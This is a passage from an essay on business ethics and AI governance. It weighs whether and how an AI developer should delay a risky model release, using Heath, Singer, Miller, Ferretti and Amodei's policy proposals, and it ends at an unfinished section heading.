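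The same reasoning also limits what the managers owe. After the delay, $1 billion of expected harm remains, so further safeguards costing more than that would not be worth buying even if they removed the danger entirely. The company could then release the model, keep its $4 billion and leave the public facing a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe without compensating anyone.

### What expected cost leaves out

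A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected loss as losing $10 billion for certain. The certain loss, spread over everyone alive, would come to little more than a dollar each, and a rich company could repay much of it. After a catastrophe, the developer's entire $5 billion profit would cover 0.05 percent of the damage, and no payment could compensate the dead. The Kaldor–Hicks standard, which requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers, is therefore a strange one to apply to harms that kill people.

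Averages are also most useful to those who can survive a bad result. An insurer with a million policies can rely on them because the good years pay for the bad ones, but a society that suffers an irreversible disaster may never reach the good years. Delay keeps both options open, because the managers can still release the model next year, with whatever they have learned by then, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. These considerations make waiting more valuable than the table suggests, but not infinitely valuable, since that would rule out ever releasing anything.

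Real managers are also unlikely to have a figure as precise as 1 in 1,000. Suppose the developer's scientists can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected harm of releasing now is then between $100 million and $100 billion, and the net result is between a gain of $4.9 billion and a loss of $95 billion. Choosing a probability in the middle would hide how little the scientists know.

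It is more useful to work backward from the profit. A $5 billion profit outweighs the expected harm only if the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is below 1 in 2,000. The managers can then ask whether their evidence shows that the chance is that low, and in this example it doesn't. An ideal regulator in their position would probably demand more tests before allowing the release, and would be reluctant to let a company that stands to gain $5 billion be the only judge of the results.

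### The theory of the second best

Several critics doubt that the ideal of perfect competition can guide conduct in real markets. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the conditions for perfect competition do not exist and that satisfying as many of them as possible does not produce the most efficient result available. He concludes that Heath's approach gives no substantive ethical guidance.

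This argument uses the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that when a market violates one condition for efficiency, violating another may produce a better result than meeting all the rest. Moriarty gives the example of a government that subsidizes gas, oil and coal, so that people use too much of them. A new subsidy for solar power would be one more distortion, yet it might do more good than abolishing one of the old subsidies. A manager who refuses to exploit one market failure while others persist could likewise leave society worse off. McMahon accepted this point and said his theory was only indirectly relevant to most actual business.

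Heath replied that managers can treat his rules as rules of thumb and examine the circumstances of each market. He argued that every voluntary exchange makes both parties better off, so companies can pursue such gains without knowing what a perfectly efficient economy would look like.

Moriarty is not persuaded, because people who buy from a price-fixing cartel also gain, or they would not buy, yet Heath forbids price-fixing. If Heath answers that cartels harm society as a whole, he faces the problem of the second best again. He could make the weaker claim that his rules generally work better than others, but he would need evidence for each rule, and some might fail. For example, a rule that investment analysts must share valuable information with everyone they trade with would give them little reason to discover it.

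Bourne (2019) makes a similar complaint about using market failure to justify government intervention. He considers it useless to compare markets with an unattainable ideal when knowledge is imperfect and governments also fail, and recommends comparing them with realistic alternatives.

These are serious objections to a general code of conduct for business, but they do little to excuse the early release. The managers are comparing two options they actually have, as Bourne recommends, and releasing early would earn $1 billion while adding $9 billion of expected harm. To defend that choice with the theory of the second best, they would have to identify another specific market distortion that the early release offsets and show that offsetting it is worth more than $8 billion. The most plausible candidate is a more reckless competitor that would otherwise take the lead, so the defense depends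 on what would happen if one company delayed.

Moriarty suggests that Heath's followers could keep his goal but give up his fixed rules, and hold that managers should do whatever produces efficient outcomes. He thinks this would turn the theory into a rather mundane kind of consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. The theory would lose its distinctive character, but the managers in the release case would get the same answer, because the expected-harm calculation is already based on outcomes.

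Mejia and Mass worry that few people in business have the training in economics, political theory and philosophy needed to recognize an objectionable market failure. This is a fair criticism of Heath's advice on pricing, since most sellers have some power over their prices and he tells them only to exercise restraint. A risk of mass death is much easier to recognize as an externality. The hard part is estimating the risk, and a developer's own scientists are probably as well placed to do that as anyone.

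### Whether the duty falls on owners or managers

Von Kriegstein accepts most of Heath's rules but thinks Heath is wrong about who must follow them first. Heath compares managers to doctors and lawyers, who need professional ethics because their clients must trust them without being able to check their work. Von Kriegstein replies that the people who trust managers this way are mainly shareholders. The comparison therefore explains why managers should not cheat shareholders, but not why they should give up profits to protect strangers.

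Von Kriegstein solves this by placing the duty on shareholders, since they are the ones who seek to gain from the market. Managers inherit the duty because people may not hire someone to do what they may not do themselves, a principle he takes from the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster. The principle has exceptions, such as hiring an expert to handle chemicals that an amateur could not handle safely, but they concern agents whose skills keep other people from harm.

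Heath has since narrowed the disagreement. Mejia and Mass report that his *Ethics for Capitalists* addresses everyone who acts in a capitalist economy, whereas his earlier work focused on professional managers.

For a manager deciding whether to release a dangerous model, it makes little difference whether she holds the duty herself or inherits it from the owners. But von Kriegstein's version answers Friedman from a premise Friedman accepts, that an executive owes the owners loyalty. If the owners may not seek the extra $1 billion at the public's expense, loyalty cannot require her to get it for them, so her duty to the owners does not conflict with her duty to the public.

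His version also makes investors responsible for the pressure they put on managers. Rauterberg predicts that shareholders will dismiss managers who sacrifice profit for ethical reasons and that, if they don't, the low share price will attract a buyer who can make money by reversing the policy. His example is ExxonMobil, which by one estimate would have to pay $85 per ton of carbon dioxide to stop exploiting the market failure behind climate change. He expects that its share price would plummet and new owners would soon drop the policy. On von Kriegstein's account these investors would be acting wrongly, though knowing this might not stop them.

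Owners could tolerate the delay in the release case, which costs a fifth of the profit from one model, more easily than an attack on the company's whole business. Heath allows that pressure from competitors may sometimes excuse a manager who breaks his rules, though it does not make her conduct right. That excuse is easier to accept when she uses a regulatory loophole that every competitor uses than when she raises the chance of catastrophe tenfold.

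### Efficiency as the foundation

Endörfer and Larue raise the objection that matters most for catastrophic risk, that efficient markets can permit severe harm. They imagine a perfectly competitive market in which Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, and Ann, who has no savings, loses her only income and starves. No market failure has occurred, because she suffers only through a change in prices, and the outcomes before and after are both Pareto efficient.

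Heath accepts that competition harms the losers but thinks its overall benefits outweigh the wrong. Endörfer and Larue answer that in their example the change produces no extra benefit to outweigh Ann's death. The state could tax Bob to save her, but Bob might then lose more than the market gave him. Heath could then no longer say that everybody wins, which was his main reason for basing his view on efficiency rather than a more controversial value such as equality.

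The release case shows the same weakness if we change the profits. Suppose releasing now would earn $15 billion and delaying would earn $5 billion, while the chances of disaster stay the same as before. After subtracting the expected harm, releasing now yields a net gain of $5 billion, against $4 billion for delaying. But releasing now still makes the public ten times as likely to suffer a catastrophe, and the owners receive all of the extra profit. If only the total matters, enough profit could justify almost any danger to other people.

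Efficiency is also an odd explanation of why smaller wrongs are wrong. Mejia and Mass describe Heath's argument that dishonesty in a sale is permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers avoid trading. They reply that no customer forgives a salesperson's lie just because the market as a whole still works. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) accepts that satisfying consumers' preferences is morally good, but treats efficiency as one good to weigh against other moral claims.

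Endörfer and Larue propose a repair based on what each affected person could accept. Companies would be free to make deals that benefit both sides, but they could not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures that foreseeably place severe burdens on third parties. On this view, such a burden is wrong because outsiders suffer it without consent or compensation. Workers might accept some air pollution in return for good jobs at a steel mill, but the people whom an AI disaster would kill get no share of the developer's profit, so raising that profit from $5 billion to $15 billion would give them no new reason to accept the risk.

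Heath also wants a justification that everyone could accept, so he might adopt some of this. Pouryousefi (2023), in *Ethics for Capitalists*, doubts he has shown that such agreement exists even for ordinary markets, and she asks whose voices it includes. Heath's fallback is to defend his rules by their good consequences instead. That would be a poor substitute in the $15 billion case, because adding up consequences seemed to justify the early release.

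Even with this repair, it is unclear how likely a severe harm must be before a company may not profit from it. Endörfer and Larue offer only a sketch and do not specify this. Dams, airlines and chemical plants all create some chance of severe harm to strangers, and so does the AI model after the delay, so a ban on any chance at all would rule out both options in the release case. If companies may instead weigh the chance against the benefits, they are back to the calculation that the constraint was supposed to limit. A sensible compromise would be to exclude every option above some maximum chance of catastrophe and then choose the most efficient of the rest. Somebody would still have to set the maximum, and managers may not be entitled to set it for the public.

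Even with a maximum, the approach is mainly about which profits managers must forgo. A developer that delays its own model has done what Heath's rule on externalities requires, even if nobody is checking other companies' models and no official is working on a law. Abraham Singer would extend managers' duties to some failures of justice as well as efficiency. But Heath says *Ethics for Capitalists* leaves aside the relationship between companies and the state, so a manager who asks what else she owes the public when the state is absent will need another theory.

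## The view that public duties pass to companies when the state fails

Under Heath's theory, managers have no duty to test every company's models, prepare for an accident or draft safety laws. These may be unallocated duties, meaning protective tasks that somebody ought to perform but that nobody has assigned to an institution. Several philosophers and management scholars think that when the state leaves such a task undone, the duty passes to those able to perform it, often large companies.

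The idea is familiar from emergencies. If a bus driver faints, the nearest passenger should grab the wheel, even though driving was never her job. Companies have owners, competitors and interests of their own, so the view needs an argument that they are in the passenger's position.

### Singer on justice failures

In *Justice Failure*, the political theorist Abraham Singer (2016) builds such an argument from Heath's premises. He links Heath's division of tasks between markets and the welfare state to a theorem of welfare economics. Under ideal conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome it prefers, including a fairly equal one, by first redistributing wealth and then leaving markets alone. Companies in such a society could ignore equality without making it harder to achieve.

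Real states redistribute less than they could, enforce rights unevenly and let donors sway elections. Singer calls it a justice failure when a state could reduce inequality without losing efficiency but does not. Heath argues on grounds of efficiency that companies must not profit from market failures. Singer replies that efficiency alone never justified the pursuit of profit, because the case for competitive markets also assumed that the state would deal with inequality. A company that profits from the state's failure to do so therefore also undermines the justification for its own pursuit of profit.

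Singer compares companies to boxers, who can fight as hard as the rules allow because a referee and a ringside doctor look after safety. He thinks the boxers cannot carry on as if nothing had changed if one side has bribed the doctor, or if the promoter has moved the fight to a state with lax licensing. The same would apply to an AI developer that moved its work to a country with no safety rules.

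Singer argues that companies must not create, worsen or profit from justice failures, and should try to repair the institutions behind them. For example, where campaign donations buy influence, a company should not donate, even if donating is legal and profitable. It may still spend money on politics to reduce corporate influence.

The comparison with market failures supports the duty not to profit much better than the duty to repair. A boxer who learns about the bribe should not take advantage of it, but it doesn't follow that he must find a new doctor. Singer sees that he needs a further reason, since companies exist mainly for efficiency rather than justice, and he offers two. Companies have far more power than individuals over hiring, investment and lobbying, and they have already taken over some of the state's work, though he thinks other scholars exaggerate how much.

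His definition also sets a very low threshold for state failure. Every real state could do more for equality, so every state counts as failing and some duty always passes to companies. For safety, it seems better to ask only whether the state's protection is adequate.

### Companies that do the work of governments

Singer took his second reason from research on political corporate social responsibility, the theory that companies should take on governing tasks where states are weak. Scherer and Palazzo (2011), in *The new political role of business in a globalized world*, question the common assumption that companies should pursue profit while the state provides public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Multinational companies often work in countries whose governments cannot provide such goods, and according to *The business firm as a political actor* (2014),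 international organizations cannot fill the gap either. A clothing company might therefore inspect its suppliers' factories in a country whose labor inspectors rarely visit them. Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016), in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, define political corporate social responsibility by such contributions to public goods.

A company that governs needs people to accept its authority. Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, argue that obeying national law no longer earns a company enough acceptance, because national governments have lost some of their ability to govern. They want companies to earn acceptance through open discussion with the people their actions affect. They developed this idea in *Toward a political conception of corporate responsibility* (2007), drawing on Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held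 that rules are legitimate when everyone affected could agree to them in free discussion.

The theory only partly fits frontier AI, because the leading developers work in countries whose governments are strong but slow to regulate it. A company that inspects factories in a failed state may be the only inspector those workers will see for decades, whereas an AI developer may be filling in for a regulator that could exist in a year or two. The developer's duty should therefore end when a regulator takes over, and the developer should not carry it out in a way that makes the regulator harder to establish. The theory fits better internationally, since no government can bind every developer in the world.

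### Changing company law instead

A weakened state can also respond by changing the rules for companies. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state*, trace the decline of Western welfare states since the mid-1970s. Scandinavian countries tied benefits more closely to work. Continental European countries moved older men into early retirement, at a cost that was hard to sustain. North America kept employment up, but pay gaps widened and the number of working poor grew.

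When welfare states were strong, a follower of Rawls could treat a company's internal rules as a private matter, because public institutions corrected any unfairness they caused. Blanc and Al-Amoudi argue that as those institutions retreat, a company's rules have more effect on who gets income, power and the social conditions for self-respect. Rules about who has a say in running a company, for instance, may then belong to the basic structure of society and have to satisfy principles of justice.

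On this account, the decline of the state gives legislators a reason to regulate matters they used to leave to companies, rather than giving managers a general mandate to pursue justice. The difficulty with AI is that legislators are behind the technology. But some laws require less knowledge than others. Before legislators understand frontier models well enough to write technical standards, they could still require every developer to have a safety officer with the power to stop a release, much as Stone wanted legally defined posts for critical tasks.

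### What moves the duty

It remains unclear why a task the state has neglected should fall to one company rather than another. The business ethicist Jeffery Smith has asked defenders of political corporate social responsibility whether companies acquire the duty because they benefit from the lack of oversight, because their activities burden other people, or because they have the power to help.

These possibilities closely match the political philosopher David Miller's account of remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. The philosopher Thom Brooks quotes Miller's view that when people are suffering and someone could relieve it, we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for doing so. Miller says an agent can be singled out because it caused the situation, is to blame for it, benefited from it, is able to remedy it or belongs to the same community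 as the victims. None of these connections automatically outranks the others.

Rawls held that well-ordered societies must help others that lack the means to establish just institutions. In Tseung's reading in *Corporations and Rawlsian Justice* (2014), his theory does not determine who should do this work during the transition, so she uses Miller's criteria to assign part of it to corporations. Frontier AI leaves a similar gap in responsibility, except that its possible victims have not yet been harmed. The problem to remedy is that nobody is protecting them from the danger they face.

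The table applies three of Miller's grounds to the release case. Contribution here covers both causing a danger and being to blame for it.

| | Capacity to prevent the harm | Contribution to the danger | Benefit from releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High: it can delay the model and build safeguards | High: it makes and releases the model | High: more profit and perhaps a lead over competitors |
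| Investors | Varies: large ones can replace directors, small ones cannot | Moderate: they supply the money | High: the extra $1 billion ultimately belongs to the owners |
| Cloud supplier | Moderate: it can withhold computing power but knows little about the model | Moderate: it supplies the computers | Some: its fees may start earlier |
| Legislature | High but slow: it can bind every company | Low: it has only failed to intervene | Some: it collects tax on the extra profit |

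Defenders of this view most often appeal to capacity. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, illustrates it with a child drowning off a beach, where the strongest swimmer seems to have the greatest responsibility. He also reports Miller's objection that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer might have a weak heart, for example. In the release case, only the developer can build the safeguards, but the government could more easily afford the $1 billion. If we went by capacity alone, we might ask the developer to delay and taxpayers to reimburse it.

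Most people would object that a company should not be paid to stop endangering others, and this objection depends on the company having contributed to the danger. If capacity alone created the duty, it would also fall on a rich oil company, which could pay for the safeguards but has no special duty to do so. Tseung notes that the public accuses corporations both of having too much power and of doing too little good with it. If power alone created public duties, corporations that did more good in response could make the complaint about their power worse.

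Knowing who benefits is more useful for deciding who should pay than who should act. A retiree whose pension fund owns a few of the developer's shares gains from an early release but can do nothing about it. But a large shareholder who knows the figures should at least support a manager who wants to delay. The cloud supplier could refuse to run the model, but refusal is a crude measure and fails if the developer can buy computing power elsewhere. A supplier that has also invested in the developer has more reason to use its influence.

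The developer ranks high on all three grounds, so it should act first. But the legislature keeps its duty when the developer acquires one, so it is misleading to say that the duty passes to the developer. Similarly, if a neighbor feeds a child whose parents neglect her, the parents still have to feed her.

Miller's principle also requires someone to hold the responsible party to account, which is normally the state's job. When the state is absent, companies largely choose their own duties and may prefer cheap or popular ones. For example, a developer might fund university courses on AI ethics while releasing a model that it should have delayed.

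### How AI experts assign responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including who was responsible for addressing them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Apart from a general question about their top concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

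The experts rated seven kinds of actors from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Suppliers of computing power and data received comparatively low scores. The study did not cover investors.

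These scores support giving developers a large share of the work, but they do not show why developers should have it. Saeri and colleagues asked for a single score for responsibility, which they defined as a mixture of capability, causal influence and obligation. Capability and causal influence are close to Miller's capacity and contribution, but obligation is what his grounds are supposed to explain. The definition did not include benefit, and this omission may have lowered the scores of cloud suppliers, which earn money from AI without designing the models.

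The experts also gave governments high scores while treating inadequate regulation as a serious risk in its own right. They do not seem to think a government loses its responsibility when it fails. Nobody asked them whether developers would be less responsible if regulators did their job well, so the study cannot show whether any duty has passed from governments to developers.

The experts' written comments on discrimination by AI systems show why cloud suppliers are a hard case. One expert argued that suppliers control which checking tools developers can get and at what price. Another doubted that anyone could hold suppliers responsible without giving up on privacy. Responsibility for catastrophic risk raises the same conflict with privacy, because a supplier can hardly detect a dangerous project without looking at what its customers are doing.

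Miller's principle applies only to harm that somebody can prevent, and the experts thought that much of this harm is preventable. They put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 percent on average, but at 12 percent if companies and governments took practical steps. Their criteria for a catastrophe included losses of $100 billion, far below the $10 trillion in the release case. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so further data would not settle it.

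### The cost to efficiency

The philosopher Charlie Blunden objects that some of Singer's duties would make markets less efficient, and that the state can often promote equality with less loss of efficiency. He argues that other duties, such as not lobbying for subsidies, already follow from Heath's theory. Heath's followers could also accept duties that make society fairer without making markets less efficient, such as staying out of most political campaigns.

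The remaining duties make the economy less efficient. If companies pay well above the market wage for the sake of fairness, they may hire fewer people, and wages no longer reflect where labor is scarce. A government could instead tax pollution and give the money to the poor, and the tax would make the economy more efficient. Blunden thinks voters should decide how much efficiency to give up for equality, and he describes the division of moral labor as more like a heuristic than a law.

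This objection does little to excuse the early release, because delay is both safer and more efficient. Efficiency and safety would conflict only if someone asked the company to buy extra safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevented.

Blunden also argues that companies are likely to neglect duties that nobody enforces, which is a reason to leave those duties to the state. That is a fair point when the state is ready to enforce them, but when it isn't, a duty that only half of companies observe may still protect more people than no duty at all. Singer accepts Heath's excuse for companies under competitive pressure, but both allow it only to a company that is trying to get its competitors to meet the same standards.

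### Whether companies can deliberate for the public

Political corporate social responsibility builds on Habermas's theory to ask companies to lead public discussion about the common good. This is a strange use of the theory. Habermas distinguished between parts of life in which people try to reach agreement and systems, such as the market, in which they mostly pursue their own interests, and he assigned companies to the market. After the financial crisis of 2008 he wrote that "politics, not capitalism, is responsible for promoting the public good".

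Hudson's *Habermasian Political Corporate Social Responsibility* quotes Glen Whelan, who concludes that a properly Habermasian theory would preserve or rebuild the traditional division of labor between multinational companies and states. Under such a theory, companies' duty would be closer to doing no harm. *Corporate Moral Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Morals* makes the related criticism that Palazzo and Scherer overlook the value of keeping politics, business and other parts of society separate. It warns that moral claims can be dangerous when people around the world disagree about fundamental questions.

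The practical worry is that a developer consulting the public about a new model chooses whom to invite, what to tell them and whether to follow their advice, all with $1 billion at stake. If the company runs the consultation badly, voters cannot remove its chief executive as they could a legislator.

Smith thinks Habermas's distinction may be less rigid than it looks. Government agencies also act strategically, yet Habermas expected citizens to hold them to moral standards, and citizens might do the same with companies. Many protective tasks also need little deliberation. A developer knows without consulting the public that people don't want to die in a disaster, but it would need a public meeting, or a better form of consultation, to decide on the public's behalf how much danger to accept in exchange for a useful model.

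### Overload and Smith's narrower duties

If companies must take on every duty the state neglects, their duties have no obvious limit. A mining company in a poor country might have to provide schools, clinics, courts and police, and its managers would probably do most of these jobs badly. Officials might also feel less pressure to do the work themselves. Smith therefore thinks companies in such places should support legitimate states rather than replace them.

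Smith proposes a narrower account of what companies owe. On his account, states create markets, through property law, contracts and incorporation, to obtain many goods besides efficiency, including health, knowledge and security. In effect, a state lets private companies decide how to supply these goods. Smith argues that a company therefore takes on responsibility for the values connected with whatever it supplies, but not for unrelated state functions such as running the courts. A drug company has duties concerning public health because it chooses which diseases to research. A social media company has duties concerning how people collect and use information.

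The proposal handles most companies well, and it gives an AI developer clear responsibility for the safety of its own models. It is less successful at limiting the developer's duties, because a general-purpose model may teach children, advise patients, write software and help run a power grid. A developer that supplies all these goods could have duties in nearly every area of public life. One could narrow the duties by counting only effects that the developer can foresee and control, but then capacity and contribution would set the limit, rather than the proposal itself.

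Smith's argument also depends on the state having handed the decision to companies. A legislature that has never heard of a risk has hardly chosen to let companies manage it. He could answer that the state has handed over a broader decision, about which models to build, and that whoever makes that decision must deal with its dangers. This seems right, and it means that developers have more responsibility when lawmakers leave a risk unaddressed by accident.

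### Duties of equality and duties of safety

Singer wrote mainly about equality, as did Blanc and Al-Amoudi, and duties of safety seem to pass to companies differently. A company that wants to correct an unequal society has to guess its share of the work, because it cannot see or control the overall distribution of wealth. The task is much clearer for a developer that wants to prevent its own model from killing people, because it is creating the danger, knows more about it than anyone else, and can reduce it without waiting for other companies to do their share.

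A government that neglects inequality for ten years can later raise taxes and repair some of the damage. It can do nothing comparable after a catastrophe, so there is also less reason to wait until the proper institution is ready. The case for companies taking on a duty to make their own products safe is therefore stronger than the case for taking on a duty to reduce inequality, even if one doubts that managers ever gave up the duty not to endanger people.

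Some safety tasks are more like reducing inequality, because they require authority or coordination that no single company can provide. These include inspecting every developer's models, tracking who has bought large numbers of advanced chips and preparing hospitals for a biological attack. A developer that demanded to inspect a competitor's unreleased model would almost certainly be refused.

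## The view that a company's first duty is to help create the regulator

Singer wanted companies to help repair failing institutions, and Ferretti (2021), in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, makes this the first duty of AI companies. In Ferretti's view, companies should obey adequate regulation where it exists and otherwise give helping governments create it priority over regulating themselves.

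### Ferretti's reasons for preferring government

Thomas Ferretti, a philosopher at the University of Greenwich, starts from Rawls and Scheffler's idea of a division of moral labor. *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a summary of his argument on Justice Everywhere, gives three reasons why governments are in principle the best agents for securing justice, even if they are not yet the best in practice.

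One reason for this view is legitimacy. Governments can settle controversial questions through democratic procedures, and they can better secure transparency and accountability. Ferretti's example is Facebook, which uses neural networks to detect hate speech, fake news and terrorist propaganda. People disagree about what belongs in these categories, and wrongful removals could undermine free speech, so he suggests that the principles for screening posts should perhaps come from a legitimate public procedure.

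Governments can also secure stable compliance, because they can punish companies that break the rules. A company's own promise may last only until its board or finances change. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) observe that public and private bodies have adopted a very large number of non-binding AI codes, seemingly without improving AI organizations' conduct. They argue that binding rules motivate companies and also give vague principles a definite meaning. When a code promises "safe" AI, for instance, the developer decides whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is safe.

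The remaining reason is that a government can coordinate efficiently, because it can collect information in one place and direct many companies at once. For example, a regulator could compare the test results of every frontier developer, whereas each developer sees mainly its own.

For these reasons, Ferretti concludes that the first-best strategy is to improve public institutions by supporting the rapid adoption of binding laws, giving lawmakers the information they need, and making governments more legitimate where they fall short. Self-regulation is second best, and permissible only when the first-best strategy is impossible. He worries that private substitutes will delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst. A voluntary code could, for example, persuade legislators that they no longer need to pass a law.

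The legitimacy argument applies less directly to safeguards than to Facebook's rules. When Facebook removes a post, it silences someone who may have had a right to speak. A developer that delays a model to make it safer only makes the public wait for a product that nobody had a right to.

### Rawls's natural duty to create just institutions

The ranking has an older basis in Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions and help create missing ones. In *A Theory of Justice*, he required people to help create them only when they can do so without sacrificing too much. The duty is natural because it binds people whatever they have agreed to do, so it applies to a manager even if her contract mentions only profit. Since Rawls was writing about persons, the duty falls most clearly on managers and owners, who can use the company to carry it out.

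This duty depends on what counts as "too much cost." Helping officials draft a law is cheap for a company that expects to earn $5 billion, but complying with the law might be expensive. A rule requiring the delay in the release case would cost the developer $1 billion. If that counted as too much, companies would be free to oppose the laws that restrained them most. It seems better not to count the loss of profits that a company should not have sought, and on Heath's view the extra $1 billion is such a profit.

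### Whether AI changes the division itself

Ferretti assumes that the old division of labor still works once the missing regulator exists. Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, is less sure. Philosophers developed their main theories of the division long before AI became widespread, and he thinks the division needs "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system".

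He contrasts two views of how principles of justice apply to AI. Some scholars hold that AI is now so entangled with economic and political life that these principles should apply directly to AI models or their makers. A developer might then have to train its models to promote equality, or let the public help shape the training. The traditional reply is that the principles apply to society's background rules, and to technology only through those rules. A company that tried to meet them by itself might even be illegitimately privatizing a public responsibility.

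Much of this dispute is about equality and democracy, and neither side has to accept that developers may expose people to disaster while waiting for a law. For catastrophic risk, it matters more whether regulatory lag is temporary. If legislators can catch up within a few years, faster agencies and a duty on companies to inform them may be enough. But if every new law addresses models that developers have already replaced, companies will keep making decisions that the traditional division assigns to the state. The public would then need some control over how companies make those decisions.

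Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has come close to this second position. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. His examples include Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may be useful, but it is still a form of self-regulation, which Ferretti would put second to helping create a regulator.

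### If a law takes two years and a release takes two months

Suppose a safety law will take two years to pass, and the developer in the release case can finish a new model every two months. It could release 12 models before the law passes. If each one carried a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1.2 percent. With safeguards on every model, it would be about 0.12 percent.

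Two years is a realistic figure. California legislators introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and a year later signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which deals mainly with transparency. AI changes much faster. Amodei points out that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years.

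Taken literally, Ferretti's ranking has the odd implication that a company able to help the government during these two years is not permitted to restrain itself, because self-regulation is permissible only when a company cannot help. He probably does not mean this, since he also says that companies seem to have no choice but to regulate themselves until the rules are up to date. It may also be possible to pass a law within two years but not before the release, in which case self-regulation, his second-best strategy, could apply in the meantime. But the ranking would still only permit the developer to delay the model, and the people at risk need the delay to be required.

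The two tasks hardly compete, since a company's policy staff can help draft a bill while its engineers build safeguards. Ferretti's ranking makes most sense as a warning against offering self-regulation in place of a law, which still allows a company to do both.

A developer's support for a law does not seem to discharge its duty to the people it endangers now. A landlord might know that the wiring in her building is dangerous, yet campaign for a stricter fire code without fixing it. Her campaign may eventually save thousands of people, but it would not justify her inaction to the families of tenants who die in a fire next month. Rawls listed the duty not to harm others separately from the duty to support just institutions. He thought it plausible that duties not to do something outweigh duties to do good, though he did not pursue the point.

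A more serious argument is that a leading AI company gains influence in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate policy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes this idea, which has long been part of Anthropic's stated strategy. On this reasoning, an early release might make the public safer overall by keeping a responsible company in the lead.

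In the release case, suppose five developers each release one such model every two months, and a law would cut the risk from each model to 1 in 10,000. Bringing the law forward by two months would lower the chance of disaster by about 45 in 10,000, while one early release adds 9 in 10,000. The early release would therefore reduce the total danger only if it had more than a one-in-five chance of bringing the law forward by two months, which is a lot to expect from one product launch. The developer is also a poor judge of those odds, because it would earn its extra $1 billion whether or not the release influenced the law.

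A company can plausibly meet a duty by supporting regulation when it cannot reduce the danger by itself, as with the danger from its competitors' models. It still has a duty to deal with the danger from its own model, which supporting regulation does not meet.

### Amodei's case for asking for transparency first

Amodei is a useful test of Ferretti's view because he has said publicly which laws he asked for and when. In his June essay, Amodei says policy is badly out of step with AI. He argues that a model can go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Early on, he says, most policymakers and companies saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology and were hard to persuade that it needed more than a hands-off approach.

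The other obstacle was ignorance. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed useless requirements and missed the main risks. He says this had already happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where fixed requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

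Anthropic therefore asked first for transparency requirements, under which developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write more precise rules. This is a sensible response to the knowledge problem in Collingridge's dilemma, but it does little about the control problem, because a developer can comply fully with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model.

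His argument is also stronger against detailed requirements than against creating a regulator. Legislators who don't yet know which tests matter can create an agency, give it experts and access, and let it write the tests later. On Ferretti's view, an uncertain company should probably have asked for an agency like that.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government authority to block unsafe releases. He said stronger measures might become necessary, but policymakers should not adopt them too early. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

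In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Developers must submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators must be able to work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.
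- Government must be able to pace the frontier, for example by delaying or blocking models that pose serious safety risks.

He also said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the principles voluntarily. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, a view close to Ferretti's.

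The June and November proposals are only five months apart. A statute that fixed the June list in detail would have lacked the speed limits that its own proponent wanted by the end of the year. This is good evidence for Amodei's worry about rigid laws, and an equally good reason to let a regulator revise its rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

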